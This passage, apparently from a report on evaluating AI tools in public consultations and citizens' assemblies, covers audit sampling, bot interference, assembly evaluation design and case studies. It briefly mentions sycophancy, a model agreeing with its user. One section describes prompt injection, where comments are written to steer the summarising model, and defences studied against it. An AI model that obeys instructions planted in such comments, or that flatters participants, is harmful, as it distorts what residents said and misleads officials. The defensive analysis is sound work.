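To find omissions, auditors have to work in the other direction, from a sample of comments to the summary. Two people read each comment without seeing the AI's labels or each other's notes, and write down its main points. They then check whether the tool's themes and the final summary include those points. Using two people shows how often humans disagree on the same comments, which gives the council a fair standard for judging the tool. If the two readers disagree about whether a comment supports the market, neither answer from the tool is clearly an error.

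The auditors should then compare error rates between groups. The Incubator for AI did this for disability and found almost no difference: reviewers changed the labels on 27.0% of responses from disabled people and 27.6% of those from others. The transport department also found no systematic differences between demographic groups. These results are encouraging, but the margins of error suggest that disabled people were the larger group in the benefits consultation, and so that it did not test how the tool treats a small minority. At the depot, a Polish speaker should code the original Polish comments, because an auditor who reads only the AI's translation can't see what was lost.

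Participants can catch mistakes that auditors miss. Weinberg recommends showing people how the tool categorised their input and letting them flag errors. Most people may never use a correction button, as happened on Habermolt, so the council should also contact a random sample of commenters, along with people from small groups. It should ask them whether the summary includes their main point and whether it attributes anything to them that they did not say, and report how many replied.

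People can recognise the facts in a text and still not accept it as their own. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes a project that condensed 2,480 community experiences into 124 stories. The stories helped community members acknowledge opposing views, but people disagreed about whether the AI-written text was authentic and whose voices mattered most. Placing a few original comments beside each theme would let assembly members read residents' own words.

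These checks take staff time, but the savings from AI can pay for them. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a government page about Consult, estimates that analysing public consultations costs £20 million a year. It says early tests suggested the tool would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods.

### Why the audit must sample small groups deliberately

A random sample is good for estimating the overall error rate but poor at protecting a small group. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which raise a concern about one immigrant neighbourhood. If auditors draw 150 comments at random, they can expect to find three that raise the concern:

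150 × 200 / 10,000 = 3

Each draw has a 98% chance of being some other comment, so the chance of missing all 200 is about

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

Even a sample that includes the concern may contain none of the tool's mistakes. Suppose the tool has mislabelled 100 of the 200 comments and made no other mistakes. A random sample of 150 has about a 22% chance of containing none of the mislabelled comments. The tool's error rate across all 10,000 comments is 1%, so the council could truthfully report 99% accuracy even though the tool had mislabelled half of the neighbourhood's comments.

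Auditors should sample the group's comments separately. If they check 60 of the group's 200 comments, they have about a 97% chance of finding at least one error even if the tool got only ten wrong. To get 60 of the group's comments by sampling randomly from all comments, they would have to read about 3,000.

The 200 comments are hard to find because the auditors cannot rely on the labels they are checking. They can select by postcode, language or housing status if residents gave those details, search for relevant words, and ask community groups how people describe the problem. They should also read a sample of comments that the tool filed under "Other" or "No reason given". These methods will not find every minority, since nobody can search for a concern they have not thought of, so the random sample is still worth taking.

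When the auditors combine the samples, they have to account for the different sampling rates. In this example, they check 60 comments from the neighbourhood group and 150 from everyone else:

| Group | Comments | Checked | Errors found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood concern | 200 | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 150 | 6 | 4% |

Dividing the 36 errors by the 210 checked comments gives 17%, which is too high because the audit deliberately checked a larger share of the group with the higher error rate. Weighting each rate by its group's share of all comments gives 4.9% (0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 4%). This is the right estimate for the whole consultation, but it hides the 50% error rate in the smaller group, so the council should publish both groups' rates.

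Weinberg proposes ruling out any tool that does not protect dissenting and uncommon views about as well as human analysts do. In the example, if two people disagreed on 10% of the neighbourhood comments and the tool was wrong on 50%, the council should not use its summary.

Human analysis can miss small groups too. The transport department's guidance suggests reading 100 to 200 responses to draw up a list of themes. A team that read 150 of the 10,000 comments would have the same 5% chance of missing the neighbourhood's concern. An AI tool that processes every comment has an advantage here, provided someone checks how it handles rare concerns.

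A random sample of 150 of the 3,000 depot comments would miss all 40 van dwellers about 13% of the time. The group is small enough for staff to read all 40 of their comments, which takes 80 minutes at two minutes each.

### When the AI changes what people think

An AI tool can influence people's opinions and then report them accurately. An AI interviewer that asks "What worries you about the vans?" invites complaints, and a follow-up question can draw attention to one issue rather than another. A draft statement can also make one compromise seem like the natural choice. Enríquez and colleagues also point to the risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person using it. An interviewer that praises every answer might make people more certain of their views without giving them a reason to be.

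*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which readers' attitudes shifted depending on whether a summary emphasised benefits or harms. About 20% of participants gave the wrong answer when asked whether they had seen an AI summary, perhaps because the label was small or they did not recognise AI-written text. Asking people is therefore not enough for the council to find out whether the AI influenced them.

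A better test is to assign residents at random to different versions of the AI interviewer. One version could ask "What could go wrong with events in the yard?" and the other "What could events bring to the area?", and both would then ask the same final question. If 52% of one group and 44% of the other support events, the wording may have moved opinion by eight points. But with 200 people in each group, a difference of up to about ten points could easily arise by chance. The council would need about 600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a real eight-point effect. Few city pilots are that large, so it makes sense to run this test on paid volunteers beforehand. A third group that answers a plain form with no AI would show whether both versions push people in the same direction.

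The council can test summaries without participants by running the same comments through two models, with several prompts and in several random orders, and comparing the results. If the van dwellers' concern appears in only two of six summaries, its place in the final text depends on luck. The transport department found that analysing the comments several times and combining the results produced better themes. A majority vote among the runs could remove a rare concern, so staff should keep any theme that appears in even one run until a person has checked it.

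The AI's drafts need a separate test, since people may accept wording just because it is in front of them. Assembly members can write down their position before and after they see the AI's draft. Some tables could receive a draft from a human facilitator instead. Seven tables are too few to measure a small effect, but if every table with an AI draft moves towards the same option and the others do not, the facilitators should find out why before the final vote.

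### Fake and coordinated participants

Some people will try to distort the result. In a 2023 UK government consultation on smoking and vaping, the health department identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses (76%) as coming from bots, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news article on the same study, reports that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes if every response had been included, but 79.6% supported them once the flagged responses were removed.

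These fakes were easy to recognise. Many were duplicates that arrived rapidly from a few internet addresses, and their data did not match the path a person takes through the form. None contained free text, and all but two answered only three questions. The study does not establish who sent them or whether the sender used AI. A language model could make fake responses more varied and add plausible comments, so the same checks might not catch a future campaign.

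The council can limit how many responses it accepts from one internet address, ask people to prove they are human, and look for sudden bursts of similar answers. But Bot Mutiny cites Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos, who points out that such barriers also keep real people out. Several van dwellers using the same library computer might look like one person submitting duplicates. The council should set suspicious responses aside instead of deleting them, let people confirm their identity by phone or in person, and publish the results with and without the responses it excluded.

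Coordinated answers may be sincere, as when members of a tenants' union send the same text because they agree with it. In an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, campaigns accounted for 665,989 of 668,433 responses. The council should count such responses as evidence that a campaign has support, but keep them separate so that one repeated argument is not mistaken for thousands of different ones. The benefits consultation handled responses from a campaign website separately. In the first round of checks on those responses, Consult's F1 scores were 0.42 and 0.46, and two reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. Consult's score rose to 0.86 in a later round with one reviewer per response, which is another reason to treat a single accuracy figure with care.

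The best protection against fake accounts is to give the number of comments as little influence as possible. The council can use open comments to collect arguments and a random sample of residents to measure support. Someone who creates 10,000 accounts can add noise to the comments, but cannot use the accounts to join an assembly chosen by lot from the city's register.

### Text written to steer the model

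A participant may also write a comment to influence the model rather than inform the council. Language models receive both their instructions and the material to summarise as text, so they can treat a comment as an instruction. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on AI-written consensus statements, using data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK. The attacks' success varied with the balance of opinion in the group and the style of the text.

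He also tested a defence that combines a detector for suspicious comments, a step that converts each opinion into a structured form before the model drafts anything, and further training that makes the model harder to steer. The structured form helps because a record such as "supports events; wants an early closing time" leaves little room for hidden instructions. The conversion also removes nuance, so auditors should compare a sample of the records with the original comments.

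A host can add its own check by removing suspicious comments and rerunning the summary. One comment among 3,000 should have almost no effect on the main themes. If removing it changes the conclusion, staff need to investigate before anyone relies on the summary. Staff should also test the tool with harmless decoy comments before the pilot. The tool should never be able to publish a summary or change the records without a person's approval.

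### Hosts and suppliers

The host can distort the result without changing any comments. An official could tell the tool to "focus on constructive suggestions", and most objections might disappear from the summary. Less obviously, officials can merge an awkward theme with a harmless one when they edit the list of themes. Editing also has legitimate uses. In the Scottish consultation, reviewers split a theme on all legally protected characteristics into separate ones, which gave them more precise information. The safeguard is to record each change and the reason for it.

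The council should publish its questions, prompts and rules for excluding responses before the consultation opens. It should also keep every version of the summary, so that officials can't run the tool repeatedly and secretly choose the version they like best. An oversight panel can then repeat the analysis with its own prompt and compare the results.

The vaping case shows why outsiders need access to the data. The health department excluded some responses, which reversed the apparent result so that it favoured restrictions the government had proposed. The evidence of fraud was strong, but the researchers could not verify how the department had classified the responses. The department refused their first request for the responses on cost grounds and withheld technical data that would have helped them check the classification. The council can avoid this by letting an independent auditor inspect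 the full records in confidence and by publishing anonymised comments wherever possible.

Suppliers have influence because they decide how a tool ranks comments and which model it uses. A supplier might favour a client's preferred result to keep the contract, or design the tool to produce tidy reports. Weinberg writes that public bodies often waive their right to audit such systems or exercise it poorly. The contract for the depot pilot should guarantee that right, require the supplier to announce any change of model, and let the council take its data elsewhere. The OECD likewise advises governments to avoid depending on one supplier and to give citizens a way to seek redress.

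Open-source software helps because outsiders can read the code, as they can with Consult. But the OECD notes that calling an AI system "open source" can mislead, since its code, training data and model may not all be public. A council that cannot inspect the model can still test it by running the same comments through another supplier's model. Where the two summaries differ, staff should check the comments to see which is right.

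## Measuring whether the whole process works

Staff can check an AI summary against the comments it came from, but they cannot check the assembly's decision in the same way. If members vote to close the night market at ten, staff have no known correct closing time to compare that with. A pleasant summer would not show that the decision was right either, because nobody can observe the summer that another plan would have produced.

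An evaluator therefore has to measure several other things, each with its own instrument. The results can differ, since members may be satisfied even if they had no effect on policy. The council should report each result separately instead of averaging them into one score.

| What to measure | Instrument | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | The same opinion questions for volunteers and for a separate random sample of residents | Checking only age, sex and education |
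| Learning | The same factual test before and after | Asking people whether they learned |
| Quality of reasoning | The Deliberative Reason Index | Treating agreement as good reasoning |
| Fairness, according to participants | A short survey after each meeting | Reading high averages as proof of success |
| Fairness, according to outsiders | A survey of residents who did not take part | Asking only about assemblies in general |
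| Losers' consent | Preferences recorded before the decision, acceptance asked afterwards | Asking before the host has responded |
| Uptake | A public log of every recommendation | Counting measures the host had already planned |
| Later results | A follow-up months after the decision | Crediting the process with everything that happens next |

### Who took part and what they learned

Organisers usually compare an assembly with the population by age, sex, education and region. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people in the UK care about those traits. In two surveys, of 1,151 and 576 people, respondents repeatedly chose between two imaginary assembly members whose traits were randomly set to match or differ from their own. Political party mattered most when the profiles included it. For an assembly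 on climate change, concern about the climate also mattered more than any demographic trait.

The researchers then treated the 1,151 respondents as a pool of volunteers and drew panels from it. Panels with demographic quotas reflected the pool's range of climate concern no better than random draws. Adding a quota for party barely helped, while a quota for climate concern reduced the error substantially. The depot council should therefore ask volunteers a question about the topic, such as whether the yard should host evening events.

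The evaluation should put the same question to a random sample of residents who have not volunteered. An assembly on household energy, run in early 2025 by researchers from the University of Turku and the Finnish Environment Institute, shows why this is needed. According to Jäske, Leino and colleagues (2025), in *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena* (in Finnish), the organisers sent a survey with their 8,000 invitations. Of the 189 people who answered, 186 also volunteered, so the survey reveals almost nothing about the views of people who declined. The assembly's 53 members did differ from the population in education, as only 8% had no more than basic schooling, compared with 25% of Finns.

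The same assembly provides a good model for measuring learning. Before and after the process, members judged ten statements about energy policy as true or false and said how sure they were. A confident correct answer scored 1, an unsure correct answer 0.75, "don't know" 0.5, an unsure wrong answer 0.25 and a confident wrong answer 0. Scores rose clearly on four statements. The largest gain, from 0.52 to 0.79, was on a statement about whether energy poverty is more common among homeowners than tenants. On the other six, scores hardly moved or the change could easily have been due to chance.

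These gains are credible evidence that members learned, but not that AI helped them, because every member used the same AI-assisted materials and nobody took the test twice without attending the assembly.

### Measuring reasoning without rewarding agreement

An assembly's level of agreement is not a reliable measure of how well its members reasoned. The political scientists Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri developed the Deliberative Reason Index to assess reasoning separately from agreement. It measures whether people who share reasons also share conclusions.

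Members rate a list of considerations, such as "Late noise harms children's sleep" and "Traders need evening customers", and then rank the policy options. For each pair of members, the evaluator calculates how closely their ratings match (a correlation *r*) and how closely their rankings match (a correlation *q*). Both run from −1, for opposite answers, to 1, for identical ones. The index is high when the average gap |*r* − *q*| across all pairs is small.

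| Pair of members | Reasons (*r*) | Options (*q*) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reasons but want opposite things | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| Share reasons and want similar things | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Differ on reasons and want different things | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Differ on reasons but want the same thing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The third pair scores as high as the second because their disagreement follows from what they believe. The last pair shows why the index is useful for testing AI. If a fluent AI draft persuades a table to back one option without changing how its members weigh the considerations, *q* rises and *r* stays the same, so the index can fall even though a simple count of agreement would show an improvement.

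The index depends on the list of considerations, so leaving one out can make sensible people look inconsistent. The index also does not check facts, so the council still needs the factual test.

### Fairness, uptake and later results

Participants nearly always rate assemblies highly. In the Finnish energy assembly, members' average agreement that they had enough chances to express their opinion was between 8.7 and 9.1 out of 10 at every meeting. *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 9.0 on the same question from Student Compass, an exercise in which 470 students at the University of Turku discussed rules for using AI in their studies. When most people choose 9 or 10, scores have almost no room to rise, even if the process improves. Specific questions, such as "Did the summary include your main point?", are more informative.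 The evaluator should also report the lowest scores, because Jäske and colleagues note that, despite good averages, a few members felt that one speaker dominated their group.

Outsiders' views matter because most people who live with a decision had no part in making it. Researchers at the University of Wuppertal evaluated the German parliament's assembly on nutrition and also surveyed the wider population. Around 80% favoured the format, according to their *Evaluation report available* (2024). People can like citizens' assemblies and still reject what one recommends, so the depot survey should describe the actual plan and ask whether residents accept it.

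To measure uptake, the council can keep a public log of each recommendation, its status and the date of any action. Some recommendations would have become policy anyway, as in Gdańsk. Before the first meeting, officials could therefore write down what they would do with the yard without an assembly and give the document to the oversight panel.

The log should contain the members' original wording. In Student Compass, 86 groups wrote 258 recommendations, which the organisers condensed into six messages. One message, that the use of AI needs clear guidelines, is so broad that the university could claim to have followed it with almost any new rule. Students rated the chance that their work would influence the university's decisions at 7.8 out of 10, but this measures their expectations rather than their actual influence. Rannankallio (2026) reports in *Clear guidelines and training on the use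 of AI* that the organisers gave the recommendations to a vice rector on 27 May 2026, which doesn't yet show that the university used them.

Some results can only be measured months later. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin used a large deliberation in the United States and a follow-up a year later, at the midterm elections, to study whether people's considered judgements influenced their votes. For the depot, the council could count noise complaints and visitors, check whether the van dwellers still have somewhere to live, and ask members in October whether they would serve again. A wet summer or a new bus route would also affect some of these figures, so they cannot prove that the plan was right, though they can show that it failed at something the members cared about.

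### An experiment in which everyone lost

Losers' consent is hard to study in a real assembly because a popular result leaves few losers. Fulay and colleagues therefore asked 181 US crowd-workers to vote on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and told every participant that the majority had decided against their choice.

The experiment compared four groups of 42 to 48 people. One group used both parts of the system, the AI interview and the chart of predicted views, one used only the interview, one used only the chart, and one used neither. In the chart, participants could open people's profiles and hear recordings of them.

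Among people who had not been interviewed, those who saw the chart gave more favourable answers. The differences in the table are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.5 would move an average person above about 69% of the comparison group.

| Outcome | Effect of the chart | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
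| Trust in the outcome | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Measured support for the policies | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

The chart increased trust without changing what people wanted, which is what losers' consent requires. But willingness to abide by the decision, the outcome closest to consent, rose only about half as much, and the evidence for that increase is weaker.

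The chart had a much smaller effect on trust among people who had been interviewed, about 0.18, which was 0.53 lower than among those who had not. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had told their stories felt more invested and so took the defeat harder. If that is right, a council that invites residents to speak at length and then overrules them may gain less from explaining its decision. However, the interviewed participants had returned after a week for a second session, while the others were new recruits, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

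Members of the comparison group voted, saw that they had lost and learned nothing about anyone else. Any explanation might have improved on that, even a page of comments chosen by a human, so the experiment could not separate the AI's contribution from the effect of hearing from real people. The researchers also selected the profiles so that the crowd appeared to oppose each participant. A council could not honestly do that, and a real crowd might be less convincing.

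The questionnaire can still be useful in a pilot. The council would record each member's preferred closing time before the vote. In April, after replying to the plan, it would ask members about fairness and their willingness to abide by the decision, and it would ask again in October. Comparing winners' answers with losers' shows how much satisfaction depends on winning.

The experiment also shows why self-reports need checking. People who saw the chart reported changing their minds, but their measured support for the policies hardly changed. Those who took the interview reported learning more about the topic, although the interviewer asked only about their own lives and opinions.

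### Why comparing one day with another misleads

The Finnish energy assembly tried to compare AI with human work by alternating them. Its members met for six days, including two online. On the first and third days, ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, condensed members' draft questions for the experts into a shorter list. On the second day, members chose the questions themselves. They rated the questions each day from 0 to 10.

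| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the final questions | AI | Members | AI |
| Setting | Online | In person | In person |
| Topic | The energy system | Flexible electricity use and climate measures | Energy poverty and energy advice |
| Usefulness of the questions | 7.90 | 5.59 | 4.43 |
| Clarity of the questions | 8.24 | 5.41 | 4.72 |

Comparing the first two days suggests that AI makes questions 2.3 points more useful, but comparing the last two suggests that it makes them 1.2 points less useful. Neither figure isolates the AI's effect, because the topic changed every day, the meetings moved from online to a hotel, and the novelty wore off. The method also changed. For one topic on the third day, facilitators ran the AI separately for each group and members could not edit the result. Almost every group received the same questions, and members complained that these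 were too general.

The ratings may also have measured the wrong thing. On the first day, when members were most satisfied, the organisers noticed that the AI had left out critical questions, such as whether Finland has to belong to the electricity exchange and what would happen if it left. After the second day, experts told the organisers that the members' own questions had put them in a difficult position. If the purpose of a hearing is to challenge experts, the second day was probably the best of the three.

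AI did better at sorting. It grouped more than 120 draft recommendations by theme and condensed 27 factual claims into a shorter list, which members then edited and voted on. A later fact-check of the claims they adopted found only one that needed correcting. The editing took longer than the organisers had planned. By the end, members rated AI's usefulness at 6.7 out of 10, about the same as on the first day, after a dip to 5.8 on the third. The facilitators' ratings varied much more, falling from 8.2 to 3.6 and then rising to 6.1.

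Jäske and colleagues recommend that members always be able to choose or edit what the AI produces. The observations support that advice well, but they cannot show how much the AI improved the assembly.

A German study of a chatbot seems to face the same limit. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes an assembly on democratic participation in a mid-sized town in North Rhine-Westphalia. Members could question a chatbot whose database contained the experts' information. The University of Wuppertal's *Im Einsatz für mehr politische Teilhabe* explains that some people do not dare to ask questions in front of an audience. The researchers observed the meetings, surveyed members before, during and after the process, and interviewed some of them. Only an abstract of the study is available, and it reports no results and mentions no comparison group.

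Without such a group, a rise in members' knowledge could come from the chatbot, the experts or the discussions. The team could have learned more by giving the chatbot to half the tables on the first day and to the other half on the second. A log of who asked questions, in public and in private, would also test the original idea directly by showing whether the chatbot's intended users, the people who were silent in the hall, used it heavily.

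### Four designs that allow a comparison

Each of four designs can separate the AI's effect from other changes to some extent, and each leaves something unanswered.

| Design | What it can attribute to the AI | What it cannot attribute to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups assigned at random to AI or human support | Differences in learning, reasoning and perceived fairness | Effects on the final decision, uptake or outsiders' trust |
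| Parallel assemblies on one question | Differences in the final result, if there are several assemblies of each kind | Almost anything, if there is only one of each |
| Staggered introduction across towns | The average change after towns adopt the tool, including in uptake | The effect of the tool apart from the training and attention that came with it |
| AI running unseen beside the existing process | Differences in output, time and cost | Any effect on the people taking part |

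Student Compass used random assignment, and its design is the strongest of the Finnish and German trials. The students met online in April 2026 in 86 groups for about two hours each, and every group had a human facilitator. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes an experiment that varied whether a group used AI while learning about the topic and whether it used AI to bring its members' viewpoints together. Crossing the two gives four kinds of group, so the researchers can estimate each effect from all the participants and test whether the two uses together have an effect that neither has alone.

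The effects of the AI are not yet known. Only an abstract of that paper is available, and it contains no results. The ratings that Kulha and colleagues have published combine groups that used AI with groups that did not, so the average of 9.5 for respectful treatment is not evidence for or against the AI.

Random assignment also requires a fair comparison. If AI tables get a helpful assistant and the other tables get nothing, the trial only tests whether help is useful. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, describes two experiments with 5,000 people in total in which the comparison groups also had tasks. One group reasoned through an issue with an AI that asked them for supporting arguments, while others wrote down their reflections or had an AI correct their grammar. The grammar task works like a placebo because it also involves time, effort and an AI. Compared with these tasks,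 the reasoning dialogue moderated extreme positions on one question about gun regulation. For the depot, a suitable comparison would be a facilitator with the same time and briefing as the AI.

Earlier research at Stanford University compared an automated moderator with human moderators. The team wanted huge numbers of groups to deliberate at once and could not train thousands of moderators, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether people in online groups with this AI-assisted moderator change in some of the same ways as participants in earlier face-to-face events. Similar changes would be encouraging, but a comparison with past events cannot isolate the moderator's effect, because the format, topic and participants differ too. The work is mostly of historical interest to anyone choosing a tool today, since current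 models can do much more in a discussion than that moderator could.

Parallel assemblies can test whether AI changes the final result, which randomly assigned tables cannot. Suppose the city runs two assemblies of 50, one with AI and one without, and 62% of the first and 54% of the second support the night market. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 19 points between samples of that size, even if members did not influence one another. With two assemblies of each kind, the council could at least see whether the AI assemblies differ from the others by more than assemblies of the same kind differ from each other. Repetition also partly makes up for the lack of a known correct answer. If assemblies with the same information keep reaching opposite conclusions, the result depends heavily on which members the lottery selected.

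In a staggered introduction, several towns adopt the tool at different times, ideally in an order drawn by lot. Towns still waiting provide an estimate of what would have happened without the tool. If residents' average trust rises from 6.0 to 6.8 in a town that has just adopted the tool, and from 6.1 to 6.6 in one that has not, the estimated effect is 0.3 points (0.8 − 0.5). This design can measure outcomes of a whole process, such as uptake, but it requires many towns and a delay before some of them get the tool.

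Running the AI unseen is the safest design and the easiest for a single council. Staff sort the comments as usual, while the AI produces its own themes, which nobody involved in the assembly sees until the end. Independent readers can compare the two sets without knowing which is which, using the same checks for faithfulness as in an audit. The comparison shows whether the AI would have missed the van dwellers, but not whether members would have trusted the AI's list or read it less critically.

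A council with a single assembly can still use a survey experiment to measure how the use of AI affects people outside the assembly. The council describes the process to a random sample of residents, mentions the AI to only half of them, and compares how many in each half accept the plan. It should run the survey while it is first announcing the plan, before most people know that AI was used, and should tell all respondents about the AI as soon as they finish.

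### How many groups a trial needs

People at the same table hear the same stories and the same dominant speaker, and follow the same facilitator, so their answers resemble one another. Eight people from one table therefore provide less information than eight people who never met. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance, from 0 if people at a table answer no more alike than strangers to 1 if they all give the same answer.

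For *n* people in groups of *m*, the number of independent people who would give the same information is

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Suppose a pilot has 24 groups of 8, with 12 groups using AI and 12 using human support, and a within-group correlation of 0.10. The divisor is 1 + 7 × 0.10 = 1.7, so the 192 participants provide about as much information as 113 independent people.

The next step is to find the smallest effect the trial can reliably detect. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that does not exist, and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. For two equal arms, these choices give

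smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × 2 / √(effective sample),

in standard deviations. With 113 people the result is about 0.53. If all 192 had been independent, it would have been 0.40. An evaluator who ignores the tables would therefore believe the trial to be considerably more sensitive than it is, and would also report too many chance differences as real.

An effect of 0.53 standard deviations is large. Members' ratings of AI in the Finnish energy assembly had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so the trial would need a true difference of about 1.3 points on the ten-point scale to detect an effect. It would probably miss an effect of 0.34, which Fulay and colleagues found for willingness to abide by a decision. Detecting an effect that small would take about 58 groups of eight.

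Adding groups helps more than adding people to existing groups, as the table shows for a correlation of 0.10.

| Groups | People per group | Total people | Effective sample | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 7 | 50 | 31 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 8 | 192 | 113 | 0.53 |
| 48 | 4 | 192 | 148 | 0.46 |
| 24 | 16 | 384 | 154 | 0.45 |
| 48 | 8 | 384 | 226 | 0.37 |
| 86 | 5 or 6 | 470 | 325 | 0.31 |

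The first row is the depot assembly. With seven tables, it could detect only an enormous effect, and the minimum is actually larger than 1.0 because the formula is too optimistic for so few groups. The last row is about the size of Student Compass, which can detect moderate effects of each use of AI. An interaction between the two uses would have to be about 0.62, twice as large as those effects, to have the same chance of being detected.

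The correlation is an assumption until someone measures it. With 24 groups, the smallest effect the trial could detect would be 0.47 if the correlation were 0.05, and 0.63 if it were 0.20. Evaluators should publish the correlation they find so that the next trial can plan better. They should also record who facilitated each group. If one person runs four tables, the results from those tables are also correlated, and if the best facilitators all work without AI, the trial can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of facilitation.

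A small trial that finds no clear difference does not show that the AI is harmless. If the 24 groups produced an estimated benefit of 0.1, the 95% interval would run from about −0.27 to 0.47, so the true effect could be moderate harm or considerable benefit.

Measurement is still useful for a council with seven tables. The council can run the AI unseen, test its questionnaire and record problems like the missing critical questions in Finland, none of which requires a large sample. If ten such councils used the same questions and randomly assigned their tables to AI or human support, they could combine results from about 70 tables.

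### What to register before the pilot starts

With eight kinds of outcome and several ways to calculate each, an evaluator can nearly always find something that improved. The losers' consent experiment measured 17 broad outcomes and highlighted effects that passed a 10% significance threshold. If the chart had no effect, we would expect one or two of the 17 to pass by chance. Chance could explain the result for willingness to abide, but not the strongest results, which were for trust and understanding.

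The evaluator can reduce this problem by placing a dated evaluation plan on a public register before recruitment begins and naming one main outcome. For the depot, this could be whether members who lost the vote on closing time accept the depot plan four weeks after the council's reply. The report still includes the other outcomes as supporting evidence. The evaluation plan should also state the exact wording of the questions, the comparison, the number of groups and the smallest difference that would matter to the council.

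It should also settle how to handle people who leave. Suppose 25 members use AI and would rate the process 7 out of 10 on average. If five who would rate it 3 go home early, the average among the remaining 20 is 8, so the process appears to improve because its critics left. The evaluator should count everyone in the group they were assigned to, try to reach those who dropped out, and report how the result would change if all the dropouts were dissatisfied. The Finnish organisers limited this problem by paying members the €200 fee only if they attended every meeting and answered the surveys.

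The plan needs a separate entry for the AI, with the model's version, its instructions and the rule for handling an update during the trial. The council should add a limit on harm that applies even if the averages look good, such as withdrawing the tool if it twice omits a small group's main concern. Finally, the plan should state what the council will do if the result is good, bad or unclear, because the council doesn't need a trial if it would buy the software in all three cases.

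### Who should do the evaluating

The host wants its process to look fair and the supplier wants to sell its tool, so neither should be the only judge. Self-evaluation is common even among researchers. Researchers at the University of Turku organised and assessed both Finnish exercises, and Kulha and colleagues call Student Compass a success as a way to develop the university's guidelines. The team behind the German chatbot is also studying its effects.

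The organisers of the Finnish energy assembly themselves reported the most damaging evidence about its use of AI, that it removed critical questions. They noticed because they had run several assemblies before and had read the original questions. An outside evaluator with a questionnaire would probably have recorded a successful first day. The council should therefore ask its staff and the supplier for logs and observations, but an independent team should choose the measures, hold the data and write the conclusions.

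To protect the independent team, its contract should have the council pay a fixed fee whatever the findings, let the team publish without approval, and allow the host and supplier to correct facts but not conclusions. The contract should also continue after the members go home, because an evaluation that ends then can measure how they felt about the process but not whether anyone acted on their work. The University of Wuppertal, for example, published its favourable evaluation of the nutrition assembly in July 2024, before early elections cut short parliament's work on the recommendations.

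## Pilots that advised governments

Governments in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea have used AI in consultations on real questions but kept the final decision themselves. Officials often later cite actions that match what participants asked for but, as in Gdańsk, such a match is weak evidence that the consultation influenced those actions.

### Bowling Green's 25-year plan

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, had about 150,000 residents at the end of 2025, and the local chamber of commerce projects 233,000 by 2050. Doug Gorman, the county's elected chief executive, took office in 2023, and that summer more than 40 local leaders attended a workshop on the projected growth. BG 2050's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) explains that the effort grew to about 100 volunteers, who split into eight groups on subjects such as housing and public health. In early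 2025 the organisers asked all residents what they wanted to see in their community over the next 25 years.

Residents could answer on a website between 14 February and 17 March 2025. According to Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI*, 7,890 of them gave input 1,034,868 times, mostly by voting on one another's 3,940 ideas. The participants made up about 5% of the county's residents. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* puts turnout at one in ten, but it compares participants with the population of Bowling Green alone, and the county figure is fairer because the conversation covered the whole county. Far more people took part than attend an ordinary meeting. Gorman told PBS that 23 people come to a town hall and 20 of them aren't happy. The website reached beyond that group, but its users also chose to take part, so their votes are not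 a representative survey of the county.

Participants voted on Polis, and AI was used only after voting closed. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that runs on Gemini, sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics, measured how much agreement they attracted, and wrote the summaries in a public web report. Estimates of the time saved vary. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* puts the work at minutes instead of months, Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* puts it at minutes instead of days or weeks, and Google Cloud gives an average saving of 28 days. They cover the analysis and the report, but not the months that volunteers then spent working out what the results meant for the county.

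Some ideas had almost unanimous support, including preserving historic buildings and attracting more medical specialists so that residents would not have to travel to Nashville, according to StateScoop. The number of ideas that count as agreed depends on the threshold. Each idea received about 263 votes on average. With that many votes and a threshold of 80%, chance could move an idea's score by about five points either way, so an idea with 77% support among all participants could easily pass.

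The data are also sparse. Participants cast about 3% of the 31 million possible votes (7,890 × 3,940), well within the range where Blair and colleagues found Polis's bridging scores unreliable. The bug that Gelauff describes began that March and may also have affected the last days of voting.

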